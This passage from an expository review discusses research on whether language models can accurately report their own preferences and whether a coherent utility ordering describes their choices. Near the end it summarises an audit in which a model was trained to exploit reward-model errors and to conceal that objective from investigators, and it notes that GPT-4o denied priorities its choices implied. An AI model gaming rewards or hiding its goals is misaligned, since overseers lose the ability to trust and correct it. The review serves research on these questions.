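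The two studies asked about different kinds of fact, which may explain why a model can report Macbeth's random preferences in flats fairly well but can't say how it differs from other models. An attribute weight affects what happens inside the model each time it compares two flats. How often a model gives way in arguments about chemistry is a fact about many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that nothing in the model represents it during any one of them. Similarly, a renter can notice that traffic puts her off, but she would probably have to keep a record to learn how often she gives way in arguments.

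The preferences also had different origins. Plunkett and colleagues chose theirs at random and gave the models 50 examples of each. Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour that emerged from ordinary training, and point out that nothing in this training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The training does include a lot of text about how AI assistants behave.

The studies' findings come closest to conflicting on the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues hadn't trained into the models. Even before the models had practised reporting, their accounts of what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal correlated with their choices at 0.40 or more. But the weights the models gave to a cereal's features weren't random, and nobody asked a different model to guess them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suspect that untrained models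 use common sense both to choose and to report. If so, GPT-4o's account of its choices for Jean Valjean could be accurate and still fit most other models equally well, as Blandfort and Pawar would expect.

The findings are therefore compatible. To connect them, researchers could train a model to give way at a randomly chosen rate in each subject, then ask it about its own behaviour and about AI in general. If its answers about itself were much more accurate than its answers about AI in general, a model could know its own tendencies when training had made them distinctive enough. If they weren't, the limit would be the kind of fact the model has to report.

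### Signs of an accurate report inside the model

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, developed the preference long before it reported it accurately. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

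Smaller models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report accurately. Two of them gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain. So a system can act consistently on a preference it can't describe, even when the preference has only five parts and the system can talk fluently about flats.

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish a *faithful* report, which is accurate, from a *grounded* one, which comes from the process it describes. Nisbett and Wilson's party guest explains his enjoyment with a theory about people in general, so his report could be faithful but not grounded.

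To look for grounding, the researchers built 32 pairs of models, each with one model based on the earlier version and one on the later. Both models in a pair had learned the same new customer's preferences and made similar choices, but only the one based on the later version reported those preferences accurately. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers estimated how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns using a score that is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated. The score averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

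A further experiment tested whether the models used the shared parts to perform both tasks. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance this restored on the other. In the accurate reporters, restoring the same amount took 8 to 12 times fewer parts.

Their explanation is that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in an early enough layer for its existing verbal mechanisms to use it. They tested this on a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

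The two groups' scores overlap, so a score doesn't reliably show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the preference they describe.

### What would count as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a higher standard for introspection, under which a report must depend on internal states that someone couldn't work out from the model's input alone, and must come from a representation of those states. A program that printed "my activity has been altered" whenever its activity passed some threshold could be right every time and still fail the second condition, because it would respond to its internal state without representing it.

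Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's internal activity as it read them. Given some examples, the model could predict which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the words did as well or better. When they made the grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common answer, so in the original experiment it may have been classifying the sentences by meaning rather than detecting its own internal activity.

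In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought, and they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated this with other models and added trials that left the internal activity unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had detected real injections better than chance also classed many of these prompts as injections. They still couldn't tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it.

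The random weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study deal well with the first condition because nothing in the prompt reveals them. Singh and colleagues note, however, that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge instead of observing the preference at work. Stored knowledge can go out of date. For example, a woman who remembers deciding that she prefers tea may keep saying so after her taste has changed. Researchers could test for this by altering the parts of a model that govern its choices and checking whether its reports change to match. Stored knowledge would be good enough for someone looking for her highest goal as long as the goal stayed the same.

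Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest, and compared the ratings with measures of the models' internal activity. The ratings matched the activity just after the question much better than the activity before it.

### Whether one ordering fits a model's choices

A model's choices may also show how its preferences fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that a utility function describes the preferences of large models well. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread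 $\sigma_x$. The probability $p$ that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the gap between the averages, divided by the combined spread $s$, into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, the model chooses $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These appeared in less than 1 per cent of triples for the largest, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce them in 25 per cent. But when the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

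*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting with seven newer models and four subjects. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. It also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking can predict which option a model names without predicting what it does.

Other tests found less coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a fixed list of statements is too easy a test, and finds preferences less coherent when the statements vary. Whether a model reasoned before answering affected coherence more than its size did. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investments almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. But they broke the standard rule that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative chances of choosing the first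 two.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' estimates of what a person would pay for different things are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay £300 for a bicycle and £200 for a scooter, it should also estimate that she would pay £100 to swap the scooter for the bicycle. No single utility function reproduced the models' answers. But these were judgements about another person's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

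*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) most directly challenges Mazeika and colleagues. Suppose a model chooses A over B nine times in ten and B over C nine times in ten. If it were following a single ordering with random noise, it should choose A over C at least nine times in ten, because A ranks further above C than above B. Chawla and colleagues gave seven models four sets of comparisons and found that, in nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain.

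That result counts against a single ordering only if the noise is the same for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues let its spread vary between options. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, the spread of A is 5, and B and C hardly vary. A then beats B about 54 per cent of the time and C about 62 per cent, although B almost always beats C. This breaks the rule even though the options have a single ordering. No choice of spreads can produce a full circle, because in Mazeika and colleagues' formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues did find full circles. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

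One proposal is that a model switches between several preference orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose it follows each of these a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Wentworth's committee avoids these circular preferences because each member can veto a trade, whereas here only one ordering applies at a time.

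In most cases, several orderings predicted new choices at least as well as one. But a single ordering was enough for one of the newer models, Gemma 4 31B, on three of the four sets, including the moral dilemmas. Describing several models' comparisons of American cities by population also took more than one ordering, even though these comparisons have factual answers. One of these models sometimes ranked Denver third and sometimes forty-first. So several orderings may reflect several values, or only confusion about the options. Chawla and colleagues add that their method can't fully distinguish multiple orderings from errors that affect related comparisons together.

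### How far up the hierarchy these results reach

Even a perfect ordering of preferences wouldn't show what goal, if any, the choices serve. Macbeth's attribute weights apply to one kind of choice, and no one asked for the reason behind his preference for low ceilings. The rates that Blandfort and Pawar measured are tendencies, which a model could have without pursuing any goal.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models treat some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Suppose one starting point leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is fairly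 good evidence that the models valued the starting points partly for what they led to. But the researchers chose the endings and didn't test whether the good endings of all 20 scenarios served some further goal.

The same study suggests that a model's choices may reveal priorities that the model denies. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say that it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. Such a mismatch alone wouldn't show that a hidden goal produced the choices because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many combinations of goals and mistakes can fit the same behavior.

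*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes closer to a top-level goal because the researchers knew the objective in advance. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing errors in such programs, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It then exploited others that it had only read about, so one objective seemed to explain many separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective. It didn't admit to having one when investigators questioned it in its usual role as an assistant, but it revealed the objective when they had it write the user's side of the conversation.

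Dai's number theorist also denies what he is pursuing, but only because he doesn't know about it. Marks and colleagues had trained their model to conceal its objective, so its denials don't show that it lacked access to the objective. Its disclosures don't show that it had examined itself either, since it might have been repeating the documents. The researchers also didn't show that everything else the model did, such as answering ordinary questions correctly, served the same objective.

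A better test would use only examples of choices to train a broad goal into a model, with no documents and no training in concealment, and then ask the model what its goal was. Jan Betley and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then report which tendency they had, as Plunkett and colleagues describe. But a tendency to take or avoid risks affects how a model pursues its goals, and two models with the same tendency could have quite different goals.
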